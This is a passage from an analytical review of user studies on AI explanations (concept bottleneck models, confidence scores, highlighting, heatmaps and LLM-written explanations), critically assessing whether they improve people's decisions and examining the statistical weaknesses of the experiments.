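All three displays with the AI's label led to significantly better decisions than no AI. With about 90 people per condition, however, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of two or three points between the displays. People who saw concepts scored slightly above the model's 80%. This would be complementarity, but the researchers did not test whether any condition differed from the model.

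The concepts seemed more useful when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The two groups did about equally well when the label was correct. The concepts therefore seem to have made people more willing to overrule wrong labels without making them reject correct ones.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047 after correcting for multiple comparisons). People with editable concepts saw the same boxes but did not do significantly better on these emails than people with the label alone. People without any AI did about as well as people with fixed concepts. The concepts may therefore have protected people from a misleading label, but they did not make anyone better at recognising fraud.

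Editing concepts did not improve decisions in this task. Participants who could edit made about seven changes on average over the ten emails. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones, so their edits were sensible but left most errors uncorrected. Their accuracy was 82% on emails where they edited something and 83% on the others.

One likely reason is that the model's labels would hardly have improved even if a user had corrected every concept box. On 1,000 test emails, the model labeled 92.3% correctly using the concepts it had detected, and 93% when the researchers gave its second stage the concept values recorded in the dataset.

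### Sparrows

The other task was to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Most people do not know these birds, but the concepts, such as a striped chest, a white throat or a yellow-to-orange eyebrow, were easy to see. The researchers used only photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible.

Both displays with concepts led to significantly better decisions than no AI, while the label alone did not. However, when compared directly, neither concept display was significantly better than the label alone. The label-only condition reached 79%, compared with 82% for fixed concepts and 83% for editable ones.

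People's advantage with AI came from the birds that the model classified correctly. They identified 74% of these correctly without AI, 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. On the birds that the model got wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Judging by the reported averages, people were right about roughly 70% of these birds without AI and only about half with fixed concepts. Concepts had seemed to protect people against wrong labels with the emails, but there was no sign of this with the birds.

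Uneven losses of participants complicate the comparison. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 had worked without AI, 38 had seen only the label and 28 had seen concepts. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but after these exclusions the groups may differ in attentiveness. To replace excluded participants, the researchers also chose conditions for the last 151 recruits instead of assigning them randomly. They report that the results were the same for the first 400 recruits, who were all randomly assigned.

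### People who never edited

Among people who could edit concepts, 36% in the email task and 35% in the sparrow task never did so. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% with the label alone, though again only just (p = 0.049).

The exclusion is a problem because it affected only one side of the comparison. People who click on boxes may be more motivated than those who don't, and the label-only condition still included its less motivated participants. Suppose that in every condition a third of the people are careless and 77% accurate, while the rest are careful and 86% accurate. The average is then 83% in every condition. If only the careless people skip the editing, excluding them raises the editing condition's average to 86%, even if editing has no effect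 on accuracy.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement in the email task. Their tables weaken this argument. Excluding the people who never edited raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to working without AI, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows. These are increases of about a quarter and about a third, so the tasks do not differ much. Motivation may also matter more when people have to study unfamiliar birds.

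The researchers attribute the gain mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors. After the exclusion, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on birds the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on birds it got right. But each person saw two birds the model got wrong and eight it got right, so the first rise added about 1.0 point to overall accuracy and the second about 1.6. The people who edited also did significantly better than those who saw only the label when the label was correct, but not when it was wrong.

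Some further evidence favours editing. Participants were right about 88% of the birds for which they edited a concept and 79% of the others. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. Their corrections could also change the label. The second stage classified all 59 test birds correctly when given the dataset's own concept values, compared with 81.4% when given detected concepts. The dataset gives every bird of a species the same values, which makes a perfect score easy, but the comparison shows that the model's errors came from wrongly detected concepts.

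However, participants chose which birds to edit, and they may have looked harder at those. An experiment could avoid both kinds of selection by requiring everyone in one condition to check every concept and comparing that whole group with people who saw only the label.

### Blackjack and skin disease

Furby and colleagues had studied editing in two smaller experiments. In the first, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get as close to 21 as they can without going over. In all but the first game, a model suggested whether to take another card, stop or give up. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy.

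They divided the players into eight groups of about 13. Four groups had a model that was 99% accurate in testing, and the other four had one that was 81% accurate. In each set of four, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw the concepts, and two could adjust the concepts with sliders.

With the better model, players who saw fixed concepts chose the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The researchers report a significant improvement across both models (p = 0.042), but they used a one-tailed test, which can only detect a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant.

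Of the 52 players who could adjust concepts, only 23 did. Adjusting did not significantly improve their moves. Players agreed with the model in 86.7% of the moves where they adjusted concepts, compared with 77.1% of other moves, and the researchers saw this as a possible sign of over-trust. But they counted a move as agreement if it matched any label the model gave before, during or after the adjustments, so a player who tried several settings had more chances to match. If we count only the model's first suggestion, agreement was 76.7%, almost the same as for the other moves.

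In the second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All the participants could see and adjust its concepts, and half also saw heatmaps. The seven people who made adjustments were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the other five.

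The dermatology experts agreed with the model's first label on 65.6% of the photographs for which they adjusted concepts and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that adjusting concepts helped people match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. But the experts may have adjusted concepts mainly when they already doubted the label. The experiment could not show whether the concepts helped, because no group saw only the label and no group worked without AI.

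In both experiments, the participants' adjustments often made the concept values more accurate, but the model's new labels were mostly no better than its original ones, except with the weaker Blackjack model. In the skin experiment, only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the label. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts, so a correction that seems important to a person may barely affect the label.

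Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and the use of sliders for true-or-false concepts, such as whether the dealer's cards add up to ten. A slider set halfway has no clear meaning for such a concept. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Das and colleagues, in which concept-based explanations improved people's performance in two games. That study had 15 people per condition. It measured how well they played after the help had ended, so it is better evidence that concepts can teach people a task than that they help people use advice.

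### How many concepts people can handle

Bogani and colleagues limited their displays to six concepts, partly because of findings by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had tested longer lists with 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants looked at photographs of places, such as shops and rooms, and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in each. A program used their marks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and the participants said which scene they thought the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

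| Display | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The first column of figures shows the share of the concepts present in a photograph that people recognised. For the groups with concepts, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest on people's marks was the one the model had chosen. The researchers used only photographs for which fully correct marks would have led to the model's answer, so a person who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall from 100% shows how much people's mistakes affected the result.

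People who had the shortest list predicted the model's output only about five points better than those who had example photographs. Individual results varied so much, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, that this difference could easily be due to chance. The people who had example photographs also took less time.

The researchers then showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model, and asked which they preferred. The longer explanations matched it more often, but 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, which is the most that many people said they would accept. It may still be more than people can handle well, since participants had earlier recognised fewer concepts when shown 16 than when shown 8.

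Checking a list of concepts that a model has filled in takes a clerk much the same work as marking the concepts from scratch, though just reading the list takes less. At the pace of these participants, checking 32 concepts would take about 45 seconds per email. A short list is easier to check but more likely to leave out a concept that matters.

### Predicting the model from discovered concepts

Sun and colleagues tested whether people could understand the concepts that ECO-Concept had discovered in text. In one test, participants saw four passages and had to find the one that did not share a concept with the others. They succeeded in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the set of texts, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did better with ECO-Concept's concepts than with those from three other methods on all seven sets of texts.

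The researchers also ran a forward simulation, in which participants predicted the model's output, on the two sets of texts whose labels people had found hardest to judge unaided. Without explanations, participants were correct for 80.8% of beer reviews and 70.8% of news articles. With explanations from ECO-Concept, these figures rose to 98.3% and 86.7%. With the other methods, they were between 83.3% and 96.7% for the reviews and between 78.3% and 83.3% for the articles.

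Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people understand the model and increase people's trust in its predictions. The claim about trust fits the results poorly, because participants' average confidence rose slightly for news articles, from 4.44 to 4.55, but fell for beer reviews, from 4.52 to 4.45.

Like any forward simulation, this one tested whether people could predict the model's answers, not whether they could judge the texts correctly. The model classified 88.5% of the beer reviews correctly, so someone who predicted its answers perfectly and gave the same ones would misclassify the other 11.5%.

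People also saw explanations for the same texts whose labels they had to predict, so a list of active concepts could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal had avoided this by testing people on new examples.

### Conditions that seem to matter

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and when people actively use them. Results from Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the list of concepts should also be short.

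Participants were more confident about emails than sparrows, choosing the highest confidence level for 25% of the emails but only 12% of the sparrows. Their accuracy without AI was similar, at 76% for emails and 73% for sparrows. Familiarity with emails may therefore have made people less interested in the explanation without much reducing their need for it.

The sparrow concepts were also easier to verify than the email concepts. When two of the researchers independently checked which concepts were present, they agreed on 90% of the judgements for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. People can see whether a bird's throat is white, but they may reasonably disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

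The sparrow task was both less familiar and easier to verify, so we cannot tell from the experiments which condition mattered. The tasks also differed in whether correcting the concepts could improve the model's labels, which may explain the editing results at least as well. To separate the conditions, researchers would need to test vague concepts in an unfamiliar task and clear concepts in a familiar one. The researchers also did not vary the number of concepts, and the evidence for active use comes from people who chose to be active.

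Sorting office email is close to the less favourable of the two tasks. A designer could make it more like the other task by choosing concepts that the clerk can check directly, such as "asks for a password" or "link leads to a different company". These would be good evidence by themselves, like the highlighted request for a password in the earlier example, provided the model could detect them reliably.

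### When the model detects a concept wrongly

A model can label most inputs correctly and still be poor at detecting individual concepts. In the tests by Bogani and colleagues, the email model detected 94% of the emails with time pressure, but only 24% of those with a reply request and 7% of those that encouraged the reader to open an attachment. Its labels were still right more than 90% of the time because other concepts usually provided enough evidence.

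Users who notice a wrongly detected concept may trust a correct label less. Bogani and colleagues examined this using the sparrows that the model had classified correctly. For people who could not edit the concepts, each wrongly detected concept multiplied the estimated odds of following the label by 0.72. Someone who would otherwise accept a correct label 90% of the time would accept it about 87% of the time with one error and about 82% with two. Errors had almost no such effect on people who could edit the concepts, possibly because they could correct the concept and see that the label stayed the same.

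This analysis was exploratory, and no bird had more than two wrongly detected concepts. The effect of errors differed significantly between fixed and editable concepts, but the decline with fixed concepts was not significant by itself.

In both tasks, people who had edited at least one concept were less likely than people who saw only the label to agree that the model could do better than a novice. Seeing the model's errors may have lowered their opinion of it, but people who already doubted it may also have been more likely to edit.

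Correcting a concept can even make a correct label wrong. Suppose the email model is given "Account closes today, reply now". It detects a problem alert and time pressure but misses the reply request, and correctly labels the email as fraudulent. The clerk sees a grey box for "reply request" and may conclude that a system which misses such an obvious request cannot be trusted. If the clerk switches the box on instead, the score moves towards "legitimate", because this model treats a reply request as a sign of an honest sender. If the score was close to the boundary, the label changes to "legitimate", which is wrong.

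## Experiments that compare explanation types directly

Most experiments test one kind of explanation at a time. These experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, so a gain of five points in one and two points in another does not show which explanation is better. A fairer comparison gives people the same cases and predictions and changes only the explanation.

### Films and their genres

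*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) compared confidence scores with highlighting. 200 people on Mechanical Turk read plot summaries of films that a program had assigned to two or three genres, such as comedy and romance. They had to decide whether each film belonged to all of its assigned genres, so a single wrong genre made "no" the correct answer.

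Each person judged 40 films, ten with each of four displays, and the researchers rotated the order of the displays. The first display showed only the genres. The second added a bar with a confidence score for each genre. The third instead let people click on a genre to highlight the sentences that pointed to it, and the fourth offered both the scores and the highlighting. In every set of ten films, the program was right on five films and wrong on the other five. Participants knew that it made mistakes, but not how often.

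The program used a separate logistic classifier for each of 16 genres. To colour the sentences, it ran the classifier on each one as if it were the whole summary, and converted the resulting probability p into a shade:

shade = max(0, p − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

This rule can hide evidence. If we split our email in two and apply the rule with the earlier logistic filter, "Account closes today" gets a phishing probability of 0.75 and a shade of 0.50. "Reply now" gets a probability of only 0.57 and a shade of 0.15. The film display would have classed it as "not influential", although the two words add 1.3 to the logit. The display also left sentences that counted against a genre uncoloured, so the highlighting never showed users a reason to disagree.

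| Display | Accuracy | Agreement with the program | Correct assignments accepted | Wrong assignments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genres only | 57.7% | 73.3% | 81.0% | 66% |
| Confidence scores | 57.7% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 67% |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59% |
| Scores and highlighted sentences | 62.2% | 71.0% | 83.1% | 59% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it because half of the assignments were wrong. People should therefore have agreed with the program half the time, but they agreed 70% to 74% of the time. Even with both explanations, they accepted well over half of the wrong assignments.

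Confidence scores alone did not change accuracy, although people rated the task as easier and the program as more understandable with them. One possible reason is that people had to combine several scores. If a film has three genres at 80% each and the errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%, but someone who sees three long bars may well feel surer than that.

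Highlighting seems to have made people more willing to reject wrong labels. Qu and colleagues give the example of a film that the classifier had wrongly labelled "Crime". The most strongly highlighted sentence was about an insurance agent, and the word "agent" had probably misled the classifier. A reader could tell at once that this was poor evidence for the label.

Only the combination led to significantly higher accuracy than the genres alone, but highlighting may also help without scores. Judging by the reported statistics, two displays had to differ by roughly 3.5 points for the difference to be significant after correction for six comparisons. Compared with the genres alone, accuracy was 4.5 points higher with the combination and 2.7 points higher with highlighting alone. The 1.8-point gap between the combination and highlighting alone could easily be due to chance.

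The researchers also calculated a normalised accuracy, on which the combination did beat highlighting alone, by 60.9% to 50.5%. Four people judged each set of ten films, each using a different display. The best of the four scored 1 and the worst scored 0. This adjusts for some sets being harder than others, but it also magnifies small differences. If the four people got five, six, six and seven films right, the two-film gap between the best and the worst would become 100 percentage points.

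Qu and colleagues suggest that the scores helped people interpret the highlighting, because people could check highlighted sentences quickly when the genre had a high score and treat them with more suspicion when it had a low one. As evidence, they found that people who also saw scores divided their time less evenly between the highlights for different genres. The difference was small, and the measure does not show which genres people concentrated on. They may have spent more time on genres with low scores, as the researchers suppose, or on genres with high scores, looking for confirmation.

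The benefit also depends on how often a program is wrong. Highlighting alone lowered acceptance of wrong assignments by 6.2 points and of correct ones by 1.0 point. If people responded the same way to a program that was right 80% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 0.2 × 6.2 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.4 points. With both highlighting and scores, the gain would be about 3 points, because people who saw both also accepted slightly more correct assignments. That increase was not significant, so the 3-point estimate is uncertain.

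The explanations seemed to help most with genres that people found difficult. For films labelled as period pieces, accuracy was 38% with the genres alone and 51% with highlighting. However, this was the only one of the 16 genres for which accuracy differed significantly between displays, and testing 16 genres will often produce one such result by chance. The classifier for period pieces was also the least accurate, so many of these films were probably labelled wrongly. People who accept most of the labels they see will do badly on such films, and anything that makes them more critical will help.

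### How people combined scores and highlighting

*Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features on How Users Scrutinize Machine-Predicted Categories* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023) describes a later study in which the researchers interviewed people who had used both explanations. Thirty people with graduate training in a scientific or technical field judged whether medical articles belonged to a topic, such as deaths from COVID-19. Each person judged 12 articles with only the topic shown and 12 with a confidence score and highlighted sentences as well. The program was again wrong about half of the articles.

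Accuracy was 60.0% without the explanations and 63.1% with them. This difference was not significant, but it is close to the one in the film experiment, and 30 people are too few to detect an effect of this size. People took about 15 seconds longer per article with the explanations. Their confidence in their decisions rose from 3.70 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, a much larger increase than in their accuracy.

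In the interviews, 21 people described using the score to form an expectation before they read the article. Some then skimmed articles with high scores and read those with low scores closely. Seven said the score influenced whether they turned on the highlighting. The highlighting then often determined what they read. Some started with the coloured sentences, some spent more time on them, and some read only those.

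People used the two explanations about equally often to confirm a decision they had already made, with 23 mentioning the highlighting and 18 the score. To question the program, they relied much more on the highlighting, which 25 people mentioned, than on the score, which eight mentioned. This fits the film results. A score of 60% is a reason to be careful, but a highlighted sentence can contain the actual mistake, such as a topic word that appears only in a remark about future research.

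Other comments show how combining a confidence score with highlighting can fail. Two people ignored the highlighting when the score was low, because they thought the program would then also highlight the wrong sentences. But the highlighted sentences may still be the most relevant ones when the score is low, which is when people most need to examine the evidence.

High scores caused the opposite problem. Some people accepted a wrong topic because its score was high and the highlighted sentences contained words related to it. The score and the highlighting came from the same classifier, so they were not independent evidence. A clerk who sees "Phishing, 95%" and the word "today" highlighted in dark red may likewise count the same evidence twice.

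Participants also misread individual types of explanation. Some took a score near 50% to mean that the program was fairly confident, although they had watched a video explaining that it meant the program was very unsure. Two people rejected correct topics only because the scores were close to 60%. Twelve thought a darker sentence must contain more words related to the topic, although a single word with a large weight could have produced the colour. Participants described their own thinking after the task, so these numbers are better evidence of which strategies exist than of how often people use them.

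### Ratings of seven explanations

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation, but their main result concerns ratings. They divided 286 people from Mechanical Turk into eight groups, one that saw no explanations and seven that each saw a different kind. Everyone answered 14 multiple-choice questions about what an imaginary person would probably prefer or do. A virtual assistant suggested answers and was right on nine of the questions.

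The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. When the assistant was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer. At the end, participants rated their agreement with 30 statements, for example that they could follow the assistant's decision-making step by step. The researchers added up the answers to get a score between 30 and 210, which they call explainability.

| Explanation | Average rating |
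|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second most likely answer | 177 |
| Three similar cases with their answers | 172 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| A relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| The share of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| A flow chart of true-or-false checks | 164 |
| No explanation | 158 |
| A probability for each answer | 145 |

Probabilities received significantly lower ratings than every other kind of explanation. This is unsurprising because many of the statements are about whether people understood how the assistant reached its answer, which a probability is not meant to show. A probability could get a poor rating here and still help someone decide when to ignore the assistant.

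Accuracy, trust and the number of suggestions people followed did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment did not show that probabilities led to worse decisions. But each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed differences of several points. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which may have made them rely less on the explanations.

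People who rated the explanations higher answered slightly more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.15. Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that explainability improves performance. But the correlation is weak and the direction of cause is unclear, because people who saw from their running score that they were doing well may have rated the explanations higher. The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had already shown that people can give higher ratings to the less useful display.

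The low rating may also depend on wording and layout. The probabilities appeared in a table, while the shares of experts appeared in a sentence, and the sentence scored 21 points higher. The researchers see this as evidence that people prefer simple sentences. However, the two formats also gave different information, because "80% of experts chose this answer" sounds like independent human support, while "80%" in a table is only the assistant's own estimate.

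### Heatmaps, similar examples and concepts

Neither experiment included concepts. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared concepts with two other kinds of explanation in a task where a mistake could be fatal in real life. Participants imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app that identified species from photographs. They had to decide whether each mushroom was edible and whether to pick it.

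*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes two earlier experiments by the same researchers, with a version of the app that combined heatmaps and similar photographs. A heatmap colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the prediction, much as relevance highlighting colours words. One experiment was online with 410 people, and the other was with 328 visitors to an art festival. In both, people made significantly more correct decisions with these explanations than without them. A general introduction to how the AI worked, which the researchers tested only online, had no significant effect.

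These experiments could not show which part of the display had helped. Most festival visitors who talked to the researchers about the explanations said they had mainly looked at the similar photographs, and many seemed to have trouble understanding the heatmaps. The researchers therefore tested the explanations separately on 501 people in four groups. One group saw no explanation, one saw heatmaps, one saw the most similar photographs, and one saw heatmaps linked to named concepts for mushrooms. The concept heatmaps were based on a method that identifies what individual units of a network respond to.

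The similar photographs improved decisions the most overall. This makes sense because a person can compare a mushroom with photographs of known species without understanding the network. If the mushroom's stem differs from those in all the photographs, the person has a reason to doubt the prediction. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but the person still has to judge whether those parts are good evidence for it.

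The effects varied considerably between mushrooms. Before the experiment, the researchers had sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and worrying ones, such as a heatmap that highlighted only the background. Concepts and similar photographs seemed to work best when a reassuring explanation accompanied a correct prediction or a worrying one accompanied an incorrect prediction. A reassuring explanation for an incorrect prediction can mislead people.

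Suppose a filter labels 100 emails and gets 80 right, and a clerk rejects a label whenever its explanation looks odd. If the explanation looks odd for 12 of the 20 wrong labels and 8 of the 80 correct ones, the clerk rejects 12 wrong labels and accepts 72 correct ones, making 84 correct decisions. If it looks odd for 4 of the wrong labels and 16 of the correct ones, the clerk makes 4 + 64 = 68 correct decisions. The clerk's rule is sensible in both cases, but an odd-looking explanation is a useful warning only in the first.

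The average result of an experiment therefore depends on which cases the researchers select. Humer and colleagues deliberately included explanations of both kinds, but perhaps not in the proportions someone would encounter in a forest. Their ranking of the three explanations might change with other cases, or with another network whose errors produced stranger heatmaps.

The result might also change with text. People can compare a few photographs at a glance, but a clerk would have to read several earlier emails to do the same. In the experiment on puzzling words, whole reviews took people longer to read than short phrases and helped them less.

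### Heatmaps and a known cue

The paper that introduced TCAV also includes an experiment with people, but it tested only heatmaps. Kim and colleagues reused their networks trained on captioned pictures. They already knew from their own checks whether the picture or the caption mattered more to these networks. They showed 50 people sets of four pictures with heatmaps and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network.

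People using the heatmaps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. A heatmap can highlight a caption even if the network hardly uses it, and people could not tell when this was the case.

None of the participants saw a TCAV score, so the experiment shows that people misread heatmaps but not how well they would have understood concepts. Researchers sometimes cite it in favour of concepts because the TCAV scores had closely matched the checks on the same networks, but that match is only evidence that the scores were accurate. People would probably have done well with the scores, since a high score for captions and a low one for pictures almost gives the answer. Even that result would not show that concepts help anyone judge a single prediction, because the question was about the network as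 a whole.

### Comparing all three

None of these experiments tested confidence scores, word highlighting and concepts on the same task, and comparing gains across separate experiments is a poor substitute. In the film experiment, people were 4.5 points more accurate when they saw confidence scores and highlighted sentences than when they saw the genres alone. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, adding concepts to the label improved accuracy by two to four points. But the film program was wrong half the time, while the models in the Bogani experiments were wrong only a fifth of the time, so people had many more errors to catch with the films.

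A direct comparison would need far more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose each participant judges ten emails and is right about three quarters of them on average. Chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Researchers would need about 340 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points between two displays. A study with one group for the label alone and one for each of the three explanations would therefore need almost 1,400 people, and testing combinations would require more.

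The table therefore compares what each explanation offers without ranking them. Its last row gives the most informative result for each, including results that show no clear benefit.

| | Confidence score | Relevance highlighting | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How likely is this label to be right? | Which words influenced the label? | Which named properties did the model detect? |
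| Scope | One prediction, though engineers can check calibration only over many | Usually one prediction | One prediction for concept activations and bottleneck models; a whole class for TCAV scores |
| What is left out | The reasons for the label | How often the model is right, and why a word matters | How often the model is right, and any property that is not on the list |
| Typical misreading | A score near 50% means that the model is fairly sure | A dark word is good evidence, and uncoloured words made no difference | Every listed concept counted towards the label |
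| What the user must know | Whether the scores are accurate for this kind of case | What the colours mean, and whether the highlighted words are good evidence | How to check whether a concept is present, and which label it supports |
| Strongest evidence on decisions | With Li and colleagues, people gained more from advice with accurate scores than from advice with inaccurate ones. With Zhang and colleagues, showing accurate scores did not improve decisions. | With Qu and colleagues, highlighted sentences and scores together raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.2%. Highlighting alone had no significant effect, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. | With Bogani and colleagues, people who saw concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the label. |

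## Why explanations can raise agreement without improving judgement

By combining many experiments, a meta-analysis can detect effects that a study with 20 or 40 people per group would miss. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for bias. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

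People working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, as in the ten-email example in the previous section, these effects are a gain of about nine points over people alone and a loss of about three points compared with the better of the two. The table compares the results with and without explanations and confidence scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

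| Display | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without confidence score | 269 | 0.66 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| With confidence score | 101 | 0.59 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both and more to the type of task and the relative skill of people and AI. That may go too far, because many of the results with and without explanations come from different experiments with different tasks. Explanations could help in some tasks and do harm in others, and the averages could still be similar.

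Studies that compare explained AI advice with AI advice alone test the effect of explanations more directly, and they also find little benefit. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested AI predictions with and without explanations in one experiment and found that predictions tended to help people, but adding explanations did not. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered 44 studies from nine papers according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), also found no additional effect of explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained and unexplained advice, and found a small gain from explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller.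 The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed the influence of each feature, similar examples, or changes that would alter the prediction.

One factor that may matter is whether people learn the right answer after each case. A clerk who deletes an email, for example, rarely finds out whether it was legitimate. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied the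 feedback itself, so the tasks with feedback may just have suited people better.

### How agreement can raise accuracy

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations improved decisions without making people better at catching the AI's errors. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, using photographs, a list of specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which judged 75% of the cars correctly. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

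| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People who saw the fullest display were the most accurate, but they overruled the fewest wrong verdicts. Between the first and last rows, the share of right advice that people followed rose by 9.6 points, and the share of wrong advice they followed rose by 8.4 points. Because the AI was right three times in four, accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 40% of the time, accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Even the best group stayed below the 75% accuracy it would have reached by always following the AI.

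### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. If so, explanations should raise agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts, and an empty explanation should raise agreement almost as much as a good one.

Lai and Tan's finding that even random highlights increased trust fits this prediction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful, could increase trust.

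The car experiment fits less well with the idea that any extra information makes a system look competent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed, so agreement between the verdicts was no evidence that the advice was right. People treated it as evidence anyway. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the share of wrong advice that they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. If any extra information made the system look competent, people should have followed its advice more often in this case too, unless the conflict put them off about as much. More likely, people responded to what the display contained, but misjudged how much it was worth. The two verdicts came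 from the same model and could share its mistakes.

Explanations written by language models allow another test, because a designer can make the same argument sound more or less convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict people's incomes and whether students would pass a course. It was right about 67% to 76% of the time. The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word so that people would read it, and participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

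People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but agreement seemed to level off or fall when the language became extreme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase agreement and reduce accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with right ones, and in some cases more. The extremely persuasive texts also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

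In this experiment, people received feedback after every decision, and explanations still gave them no advantage over the prediction alone. This counts against the more hopeful reading of Berger and colleagues' results. But twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, and a person's income is hard to verify from a few facts about them, even with good feedback.

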